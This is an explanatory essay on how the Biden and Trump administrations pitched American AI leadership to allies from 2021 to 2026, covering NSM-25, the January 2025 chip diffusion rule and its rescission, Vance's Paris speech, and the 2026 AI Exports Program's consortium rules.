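# How the US government has presented American AI leadership to allies and partners, 2021 to 2026

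## The Biden administration's case for leadership on behalf of democracies, 2021 to 2024

The United States is home to most of the leading artificial intelligence companies, and since 2021 two administrations have told other governments that they benefit from this lead too. Joe Biden's administration argued mostly from democratic values and common rules, while Donald Trump's, in office since January 2025, has put more emphasis on selling American technology. Both addressed "allies and partners", an official phrase for treaty allies and other cooperating states, though the states included vary from document to document.

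Washington can share, sell or withhold parts of the AI stack, meaning everything needed to run AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists the stack's layers, from chips, data centers and cloud services through data and models to security and applications. American firms dominate chip design and the models that run on the chips, but not chip manufacturing, so the American lead depends partly on allies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It relies on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and material.

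Washington denies technology to other countries mainly through export controls, which are legal powers to forbid or license the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. In October 2022 the Biden administration used them to cut China off from advanced AI chips (processors powerful enough to train or run leading models) and the tools for making them. American controls can also cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments added their own controls at Washington's urging.

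### Common rules, 2021 to 2024

A month after taking office, on 19 February 2021, Biden told the Munich Security Conference that democracies had to shape the rules for AI and other new technologies so that these would lift people up and not hold them down. Secretary of State Antony Blinken went further on 13 July 2021, telling a Washington summit on emerging technology that democracies had to make a positive case for their own approach and then deliver on it, not only criticize what China and Russia did with technology. By 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London during Britain's AI safety summit, the argument focused more on the United States. Harris pointed out that American companies led the field, and claimed that no other country could build a global consensus on AI the way the United States could.

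In Munich the administration had proposed that democracies write rules together, but by London it was presenting the United States as the natural convener because it had the leading companies, and treating that lead as a reason for other countries to follow.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, listed the results in a speech on 24 October 2024. The United States and the other rich democracies in the G7 had drawn up an international code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI. The United States had also agreed on principles with more than two dozen countries at summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and had written a political declaration on the military use of AI, which 56 countries had signed, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) of the same day. It had also sponsored the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed unanimously with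 China as a co-sponsor.

Partners could negotiate the wording of these texts or decline to sign them. But the texts are statements of principle and voluntary codes with no means of enforcement, and none of them gives partners a say over who may buy chips. China, Washington's chief rival, also co-sponsored the agreement with the widest support, which fits awkwardly with a case built on democracies.

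### The October 2024 memorandum

On the day of Sullivan's speech, twelve days before the presidential election, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25. Such a memorandum is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a treaty or an offer to other countries. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 mandatory tasks in it.

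Other governments were among the memorandum's intended readers, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022, American officials had justified the chip controls by citing China's military, especially its work on weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this didn't fully justify reversing 25 years of trade policy. The memorandum gave a fuller justification by citing the strategic importance of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. CSIS also read it as an attempt to reassure allies and partners that they stood to benefit from the American strategy.

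Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI, with safeguards, for national security; and to continue building a framework for international AI governance with "a wide range of allies and partners". Under section 2(c), success required both technical preeminence and American leadership in developing effective global norms and working through institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values.

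Only one sentence, in section 3, explains why anyone else should want an American lead. After listing the benefits to the United States (military applications, economic growth and avoiding strategic surprise), the White House added that American leadership lets "like-minded entities" reduce the risks of AI misuse and accidents together, stop digital authoritarianism from spreading unchecked, and give priority to vital research. It did not explain how. The idea is probably that the country with the most capable models meets their dangers first, can test for them and share the findings, and has the standing to propose standards. A government that can buy American technology also has less need to buy Chinese technology. In section 1, the White House made the reverse claim, that safety, human rights and democratic norms would erode worldwide if the United States gave up its edge.

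An ally could easily agree that an American lead was better than a Chinese one and still doubt the rest of the administration's case. The promised benefits would arrive only if Washington kept using its lead for common purposes, and a memorandum could commit an administration to that only until a president changed it. A foreign government also could not decide for itself whether it counted as like-minded.

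The most concrete promise is in section 4.1(h). The United States "must invest in and proactively enable" the joint development and deployment of AI with "select allies and partners". The assignment attached to it is much smaller: a study of whether this was feasible, which the Pentagon was to complete within 150 days in coordination with the State Department and the intelligence director's office. The study was to cover

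- a possible list of suitable countries,
- the forums in which to approach them,
- ideas for joint projects and ways of testing the results at the right level of classification,
- existing agreements on which to build.

In a separate review of their policies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to consider obstacles to sharing AI models with allies and partners. Section 4 thus narrowed the "wide range" of section 2 to a selection made by American officials.

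Section 5 contains a single assignment for the third objective. The State Department, working with five other bodies, had 120 days to produce a strategy for advancing international norms on AI. The strategy had to cover relations with allies and partners, dealings with competitors, and work in the United Nations, the G7 and technical organizations. It also had to promote shared definitions and standards that were "as consistent as possible" with American domestic policy, including Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a White House budget office memorandum on how agencies use AI. The same requirement applied to texts that Washington already supported, such as the G7 code and the UN resolution. The United States would therefore have largely set the starting point for discussions with its partners.

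Some passages conflict with partners' interests. Biden wanted the United States to remain the most attractive destination for the world's AI talent and home to its most sophisticated computing facilities, and he ordered agencies to help bring in foreign experts. This recruitment can take researchers away from partners such as Canada and France. Section 3.2 names "technology transfer and data localization requirements" as gray-zone methods (hostile tactics short of open conflict) that foreign actors may use to try to obtain American intellectual property. Data localization rules require companies to keep data inside a country's borders. Friendly governments use them too, often because they want some control over the technology they depend on.

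### "Protect and promote"

Sullivan presented the memorandum to officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington, and spoke more openly about commercial competition than Biden had in the text. He said American companies were competing directly with Chinese firms such as Huawei to provide digital services abroad, and that the administration supported them because it wanted other countries to see America as their "technology partner of choice". He added that developing countries in particular did not want to be left behind.

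The policy, called "protect and promote" for short, was to protect the most advanced technology and promote the adoption of AI everywhere else. Sullivan previewed a global approach to the spread of AI that became the diffusion rule of January 2025, and said it came out of a year of conversations with allies, industry and partners. The government would manage exports of the most advanced chips. Other countries would have broad access to computing power "behind the bleeding-edge", which Sullivan thought could still transform health, agriculture and manufacturing. Washington would help American AI companies form partnerships abroad and set the safety and security standards for them.

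The United States already had one such partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which is not a treaty ally. The two countries had made an agreement on data centers and energy after Microsoft struck a deal with the Emirati firm G42. The goals of "protect" and "promote" could conflict even among American officials. CSIS reported that some American national security leaders objected, asking why Washington would help a strategic technology leave the country.

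Sullivan warned that China was building digital infrastructure that would not protect sensitive data, could serve mass surveillance, censorship and misinformation, and could leave countries open to coercion. He argued that the United States therefore had to offer "a more attractive path", ideally before countries became so committed to Chinese infrastructure that switching would be expensive and difficult.

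This is a good argument for caution about Chinese equipment, and the point about switching costs is hard to dispute, but both apply to American equipment too. A country that runs its hospitals on American cloud services and models would also find it expensive to leave, and the United States could use its licensing system to put pressure on that country. Sullivan's implicit answer was that the United States would behave differently because of its values and rules. A partner that accepted this answer was relying on American conduct, without a contract or right of appeal.

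### What critics made of it

The memorandum and the speech offered partners safer models, research on AI risks, computing power somewhat short of the best, help in dealing with American companies and, for a few, joint work on military and intelligence systems. Partners had less say in decisions. They could negotiate voluntary codes, vote in the United Nations and talk to American officials before Washington settled its export policy, but the US government still chose the countries for joint development, licensed chips and set the standards for partnerships. Allies also had to seek out oversight for themselves. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, urged close allies and Congress to try to understand how the executive branch was carrying out the memorandum.

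Few American reviewers dwelt on this. The Atlantic Council, a think tank with a strong interest in alliances, gathered experts to annotate the text. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their main concerns as vague definitions, weak accountability, narrowly drafted prohibitions and overreliance on AI.

Two critics did address the international part, from nearly opposite positions. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, Hamza Chaudhry welcomed much of the memorandum in *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) but cautioned against "a purely competitive approach to AI development". He argued that the United States had to work with strategic competitors as well as allies, because a stable framework for governing AI would be harder to build without them. The administration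 could reply that it was doing some of this. China had co-sponsored the UN resolution, American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and the State Department's strategy was to include guidance on engaging competitors. Sullivan defended such talks as a way to understand risks and correct misperceptions. Still, the talks were a small part of a plan devoted mostly to staying ahead, and a lead over China would not by itself protect allies from an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

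In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally skeptical of technology regulation, thought the administration was too hopeful about norms. He judged the section on international governance the weakest and least developed part of the memorandum. In his view, the European Union was already adopting stricter rules that could hurt American companies, China was unlikely to heed American proclamations, and Chinese investment and economic diplomacy would outweigh talk of principles in the poorer countries of the Global South. Castro did support joint development with allies, and considered a larger American-led coalition essential for staying competitive with China.

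The memorandum's structure largely supports Castro, since only one of its more than 80 assignments concerns norms. The point about Europe is also strong, because the memorandum called for international standards that matched American policy just after the EU had passed its own binding AI law. The record on China is more mixed, though co-sponsoring a non-binding resolution commits a government to little. Sullivan had partly conceded the objection about the Global South by promising computing power and partnerships alongside the principles. Neither the speech nor the memorandum included funding on the scale of Chinese infrastructure lending.

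### What became of the memorandum

Biden signed the memorandum with 88 days left in office. The State Department had 120 days to complete its task, until 21 February 2025, and the Pentagon had 150 days, until 23 March. Both deadlines fell after Trump took office, so the tasks passed to his appointees.

In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), issued on 20 January, Trump revoked the 2023 AI order that the new international norms were supposed to agree with. He also gave the national security adviser 45 days to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend which to rescind. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything their predecessors had done under the revoked order, and to revise the budget office's memorandum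 within 60 days. A State Department official working on the norms strategy that February would have had to align it with the revoked order and a budget office memorandum that was about to change.

The memorandum survived these orders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after the second order, said that the new administration would have to re-evaluate the memorandum but might keep much of it, since both aimed at American leadership. Shaw had pointed out that a president can tell agencies to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum well before any formal repeal. It is not publicly known whether the State Department ever wrote its strategy. No published version seems to exist, and the assignment stayed formally in force for another fifteen months.

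On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gave domestic reasons, saying that Biden's text had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single vendors. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the policy for national security agencies. That seems fair for the military provisions, where both presidents wanted faster adoption and accountable commanders, but it does not hold for diplomacy. Horowitz's co-author, Vinh Nguyen, observed that the Biden framework had promoted shared international norms, whereas the new one concentrates on testing and assurance inside the government.

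In October 2024 Owen Daniels of CSET, a technology and security center at Georgetown University, counted the memorandum among the "costly signals" that Washington was sending to allies, partners and competitors about the responsible use of military AI. A signal is costly if the sender loses something by going back on it. Washington later withdrew the memorandum in a single line, and neither the fact sheet nor the new memorandum mentions the joint development that Biden had offered allies.

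NSPM-11 mentions allies once. It requires the intelligence director to study foreign AI technologies and policies that threaten the United States, and the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies and partners, "as appropriate". The task has no deadline. In the same month, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reported that the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any AI framework, although a senior State Department official said conversations with allies about coordination were continuing.

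## Chip limits, the Paris speech and a new offer, January to May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the controls that Sullivan had previewed. The diffusion rule, as it became known, set numerical limits on how much computing power most partners could buy. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and that the United States not move the technology offshore.

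### Who could buy what

The department required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that varied by country. Companies based in 18 places could buy any number without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions, such as not passing the chips on to firms based elsewhere. The 18 were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Officials gave two criteria for this first group: the government guarded against diversion (the passing of chips to forbidden users), and local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. They did not publish an assessment of any individual country.

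Countries of concern remained under the existing strict controls. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. All other countries fell into a middle group.

The limits for the middle group were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, has a TPP of about 15,800.

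| Buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a country | 790 million in total, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government had an agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted company in one country | 5.06 billion by 2027 | 320,000 |

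The department measured the limits in computing power, so a country that bought faster chips could have fewer of them. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported a CSIS warning that the limits could effectively shrink as hardware improved.

To double its country's limit, a government had to assure Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The White House said these agreements would align a partner's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. No government seems to have received the increase. In late July 2025, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation, still listed no countries under the heading for it.

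A country could receive far more chips through companies that Washington had vetted. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), export control guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sales to these companies did not count toward the national limit. Companies from the United States and the first group could get a single approval for most of the world, then place up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one country of the middle group and up to 25 percent in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* explained that officials chose limits for vetted companies from the middle group that would allow them to train models about twelve months, or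 one generation, behind the leaders.

The department also placed its first controls on model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Exporters needed a license for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the department would generally refuse one for buyers outside the first group. Published weights were exempt, and people everywhere could still use American models over the internet.

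The middle group therefore got more definite terms than the promises in Biden's memorandum, with known chip quantities and a presumption that the department would approve licenses up to the limit. But the limit also showed these countries how far behind Washington intended to keep them.

### The allies left out

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists all eleven members from formerly communist central and eastern Europe, including Poland, along with Austria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta and Portugal. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were also in the group. Outside Europe, the group included Israel and Mexico, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025), as well as India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

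The European commissioners for technology and trade objected the same day. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and wanted all its members to be able to buy chips without limits. Members of the European Parliament complained that Washington was dividing the single market. The rule put a licensing border between Germany and Poland, although goods normally move freely between them. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, objected to the unequal treatment of NATO allies. Science|Business reported fears in *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) that the limits could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

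*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, said that countries in the middle group might have to import the most advanced models. It advised Poland and the EU to negotiate with the incoming Trump administration during the rule's consultation period.

American chip companies objected even more strongly. NVIDIA called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and argued that it would control technology already common in gaming computers without making the United States safer. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" and complained that officials had taken no meaningful input from industry. NVIDIA and the association's members had sales to lose, and NVIDIA had more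 than 80 percent of the market for the chips the rule covered.

The White House pointed to ten months of discussions with industry, Congress and foreign partners. The commissioners confirmed that they had raised their concerns with the Biden administration, so at least some partners were heard, though this did not get them onto the list.

The Commerce Department had evidence that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. That is a good reason to watch large orders from unfamiliar buyers, but a weaker one for limiting Portugal's total purchases. The limits make more sense as a way to keep the largest data centers in the United States and a few allied countries. The White House also stated this aim, writing of "keeping frontier training at home".

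Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, 120 days after its publication, so Trump's appointees would decide whether to enforce it.

### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance gave other governments the first full account of the new administration's position. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the summit with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley with a focus on AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said early in his speech, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", and gave his subject as "AI opportunity".

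He announced four points:

1. The administration would keep American AI "the gold standard, worldwide" and make the United States "the partner of choice" for foreign countries and businesses.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.
4. The administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", so that AI created jobs in the United States.

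Vance then turned to the American lead. He claimed that "the US possesses all components across the full AI stack" and named chip design, frontier algorithms and applications. He left out chip manufacturing, with good reason, because the US depended on Taiwan for it. He also promised that "the most powerful AI systems are built in the US" with chips that Americans had both designed and made. This works as a statement of intent, though it was wrong as a description of 2025. For partners, it meant that the strongest systems would remain under American control, much as the diffusion rule was meant to ensure.

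Vance then said that leading did not mean going it alone and that "America wants to partner with all of you". He wanted to begin the AI revolution "with the spirit of openness and collaboration". But he said that creating the necessary trust would require international regulation that fostered AI "rather than strangles it", and that Europeans in particular needed to be more optimistic. He added that the administration was preparing an AI action plan without an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

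Vance then said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and warned that "America cannot and will not accept that". He gave two European laws as examples of existing burdens: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation, whose compliance costs he thought fell hard on small firms. This warning undercut his earlier suggestion that other countries could choose their own model, since a European government could hardly do so without regulating American companies, the largest that Europe's digital laws cover.

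Vance then criticized friendly countries for losing industry and reliable power. He argued that building power plants and factories, not "hand-wringing about safety," would win the AI future. He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. As an example of bias, he recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

His last request concerned the choice of AI suppliers. Vance argued that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and said the United States would work with allies and partners to "strengthen and extend" protections for American chips and AI. He compared the choice to earlier purchases of cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment. Partnering with such regimes, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize the country's information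 infrastructure.

Vance ended the speech by promising American workers higher wages, training and "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions. He also said that governments, businesses and unions should help workers all over the world. But he made no comparable promise to foreign governments, and he didn't mention the chip limits, which had not been repealed and which the European Parliament was scheduled to debate that day.

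### What had changed since Biden

Biden had based the case for American leadership on shared risks and democratic values. Vance appealed more to economic interest. He said American technology was the best available and that countries adopting it could share in an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine. Both warned about authoritarian technology. Partners could accept Vance's case without believing as much in American virtue, but it also gave them less reason to care whether the leader was the United States or another supplier with good products and decent security.

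Biden's first objective had included safety, but in Paris Vance presented it mostly as an obstacle. He did concede near the end of his speech that safety concerns should not "go out the window".

Biden, like Vance, had wanted international standards to follow American policy, but his officials had negotiated common texts with other governments. Vance spoke of international regulatory regimes but proposed no text or institution for creating them, and he mainly described what they should not do. Partners therefore no longer had a drafting process in which to argue their case.

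The two administrations were closest on China. Vance repeated Sullivan's warning about dependence on Chinese infrastructure, though he did not name China. But Biden's officials had also dealt with Beijing directly, whereas Vance spoke only of blocking adversaries.

Sullivan had used the same phrase, "partner of choice", four months earlier. The commercial ambition in Vance's speech was therefore not new, but he put it first and dropped most of the commitments that had accompanied it.

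### The declaration and the response

About 60 governments, the EU and the African Union signed the summit's closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* lists France, China and India among the signatories. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, calls for AI that is ethical, safe and based on human rights, and for narrower digital divides between countries.

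The Law Gazette reported that the American government gave no official reason for refusing. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* relayed reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Both explanations are consistent with the speech, but they are secondhand.

Britain did explain why it refused to sign the declaration, and its objection was almost the opposite of the American position. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman did not know the American reasons, and a government source denied that Britain was trying to please Washington. Britain signed separate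 agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, reported that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused to sign by the end of the day.

Macron answered Vance in his closing address, after the vice president had left. The German broadcaster DW reported that Macron agreed on cutting red tape but defended regulation as necessary for trustworthy AI. He had also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments for France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI across Europe. European leaders thus accepted part of Vance's economic argument but responded by trying to build more capacity of their own.

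In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, welcomed the speech as a rejection of regulation based on precaution. It thought Vance had left Europe a chance to become a technology leader again. It also gave partners a reason to want lighter rules for American companies. If regulation weakened Western firms, it argued, authoritarian governments would fill the gap, harming free speech and privacy as well as growth.

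This argument is better than Vance's threat because it appeals to something Europeans want, but its strength depends on how much of Europe's lag comes from regulation. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed burdensome rules, but also expensive energy, a fragmented market and a shortage of investment. Europe could not fix the last three by going easier on American firms. R Street also treated the interests of American companies and of free societies as nearly the same, but many Europeans disagree, which is partly why Europe has its data protection law.

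### The end of the chip limits

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: that the requirements would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries", though the department did not define "trusted".

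Allies in the middle group, such as Poland and Portugal, had got what they most wanted and could go on buying chips without a national limit. Sales to the Gulf states and some other countries still required licenses under controls from 2023. The end of the rule removed the Gulf states' ceiling, but also the presumption that the department would approve sales below it.

The department promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule, but it was slow to issue either. The list of first-group countries was still in the regulations in July 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended a paragraph that the diffusion rule had created, which suggests that the rule's text was still in place. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported early in 2026 that the department denied plans to revive the rule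 and was working on a new approach.

On the day of the rescission, the department also issued guidance on the risks of using certain Huawei Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The guidance placed new demands on partners, whose companies could break American law by buying the Huawei chips, even in their own countries.

Trump was in the Gulf that week, negotiating country by country. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. On 15 May the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would run data centers there and sell cloud services across the region. In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centers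 at least as large as their own and to align their security rules more closely with Washington's.

Press reports put the Emirati allowance at up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. On those figures, G42 alone would receive about twice as many chips in one year as the diffusion rule had allowed all ordinary buyers in the country through 2027. The Emirates had obtained these terms by offering money, energy and security commitments, which few other countries in the middle group could match. But the two governments announced only an outline of the agreement, and the Commerce Department still had to license the chips.

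## The program to export the full American AI stack, July 2025 to November 2026

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Vance had mentioned in Paris. Most of it concerned innovation and infrastructure in the United States. The last of its three parts, on policy toward other countries, called for the United States to export its full AI stack, including hardware, models, applications and technical standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance.

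The White House argued that if American companies failed to meet other countries' demand for AI, buyers would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them. Sullivan had also worried about countries becoming locked into Chinese infrastructure, but Biden's officials later limited how many chips most partners could buy. The Action Plan instead treated unmet demand as a danger in itself.

The fear of losing customers to China was better founded for models than for chips, at least in the short run. In 2025 Huawei made far fewer advanced AI chips than Nvidia, so a country that could not get American chips had few alternatives. But Chinese developers offered good open-weight models, which anyone could download and run, including on American chips.

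In the plan, the White House supported cooperation among like-minded countries but was wary of common rules. It complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had led to burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. Nine months earlier, Sullivan had listed the G7's code as an achievement. Under the plan, American diplomats were to stay in the international bodies and argue for approaches that favored innovation and American values.

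The White House wanted allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies no longer could. If allies backfilled anyway, Washington was to press them to comply, using secondary tariffs (duties that punish a country for its dealings with another) and American controls on foreign-made goods. The countries most exposed to this threat were those with the most to sell, such as the Netherlands and Japan.

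### What the president ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on the same day. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. According to the department's later request for public comment in the Federal Register, the order called for consortia of companies to propose export packages covering the full stack. Each consortium had to name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal support it wanted, and comply with export controls.

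The Secretary of Commerce was to choose among the proposals in consultation with the White House science office and the Departments of State, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). A group chaired by the Secretary of State would then coordinate federal financing for the chosen packages. The order listed loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies as forms of support.

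Other governments had no part in choosing the packages. The department did list potential buyers among the possible respondents to its October 2025 request for comment, which drew 238 responses. It asked what role, "if any", foreign countries should play in forming consortia, and whether to create a "trusted partner" program for foreign countries and companies. The rules it published in April 2026 did not include a trusted partner program.

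Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the program's rollout as delayed and sometimes marred by confusion. In March the Commerce Department promised to call for proposals from two kinds of consortium, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). "Pre-set" consortia would be standing teams with a complete offer, and "on-demand" consortia would form around a particular deal. The call that opened on 1 April covered only pre-set consortia.

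### The rules for a package

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each consortium to cover five layers of the stack. The largest supplier in each layer, by value, had to be a member, though one company could supply several layers. The department allowed for sales that used only some of the layers.

An American company had to lead the consortium as its "anchor member". The company needed experience selling abroad, and its legal home and main place of business had to be in the United States. American subsidiaries of foreign groups did not qualify, so Samsung's American arm, for example, could join a consortium but not lead one.

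The ownership and content rules varied by layer.

| Layer | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | Presumed acceptable if at least 51 percent of the value is US content |
| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | No supplier from a country of concern, or with a majority owner there |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | The owner of the model's intellectual property must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled |
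| 4. Security | Protection of models and systems | Same as layer 2 |
| 5. Applications | Software for health care, finance or government | Same as layer 2 |

The hardware rule is based on where manufacturing creates value, so a chip does not count as American just because an American company designs or sells it. Suppose a package's hardware costs $100 million, of which $60 million pays for chips made in Taiwan. If none of the chips' value counted as American, the package could reach at most 40 percent US content, even if a Californian company had designed every chip. Some of their value might count, because the definition includes American inputs and services associated with manufacturing, but the notice does not mention design.

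Many packages built around the best American chips might have trouble passing this test, although Vance had claimed in Paris that the United States possessed every component of the stack. A package below 51 percent was not automatically disqualified, and department officials could ask the companies to adjust it. The rule still favors chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona over those it makes in Taiwan, which may not please Taiwan, whose security depends partly on being hard to replace as a chipmaker.

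No member, subcontractor or local partner could be based in a country of concern, which the notice defines by reference to a defense law, or have a majority owner there. The wording for models was stricter. It did not mention a majority, so a smaller Chinese stake might also rule a model out. The department also refused any package with an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, although a cost-conscious buyer might well want one. The rules were somewhat looser for hardware. Applicants had to disclose products from companies linked to countries of concern, which suggests that officials were prepared to consider a package with some Chinese parts.

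Passing these tests made a proposal eligible. The Secretary of Commerce then decided, after consulting the other departments, whether it served the US national interest. Officials used no scoring formula but considered the goals of Trump's order, the security risks, and whether the package met American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones suited to the market. There was no limit on the number of packages, and the department said it would designate every proposal it found to be in the national interest.

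The program treated the buyer country's interests mainly as evidence of demand. Applicants had to name at least one target market and explain how selling there would help the United States, but they did not need an interested customer. Letters of intent were optional, as were plans to train local workers or supply energy for a data center.

### A hypothetical package for France

Suppose an American cloud company assembles a package for France. It provides cloud services and security tools, and other American companies provide the data systems and applications. A French-owned company provides a proprietary model, whose weights it does not publish. The hardware reaches 51 percent US content, and nobody involved has ties to a country of concern.

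The package fails the ordinary ownership test because Americans do not own most of the French company that developed the model. If the company had published the weights, the consortium could have passed by having an American company deploy, adapt, secure and support the model. Because the model is proprietary, the consortium can qualify only through an exception for what the department calls "National Champion Enterprises".

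In exceptional cases, the department may accept a foreign supplier of models, or a foreign company as the largest supplier of the hardware layer. Applicants must explain why including the company would advance the American national interest, and the Secretary of Commerce decides case by case.

If the secretary agrees, American officials can offer the package in France but not in Spain, because the exception applies only in the foreign company's home country. For Spain, the consortium would need to replace the French model with an American one or a suitable open-weight model. The French company could still sell its model to Spanish customers by itself, but it might then compete with an American package backed by the US government.

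The diffusion rule had also treated members of the EU's single market differently from one another. The export program's restriction is much milder, because it affects only which products American officials promote, and companies remain free to sell. But it makes the exception less useful to a government like France's, which wants its AI companies to sell across Europe and beyond. A French company can help an American consortium win customers in France, while the American members can use their own products in packages for any approved market.

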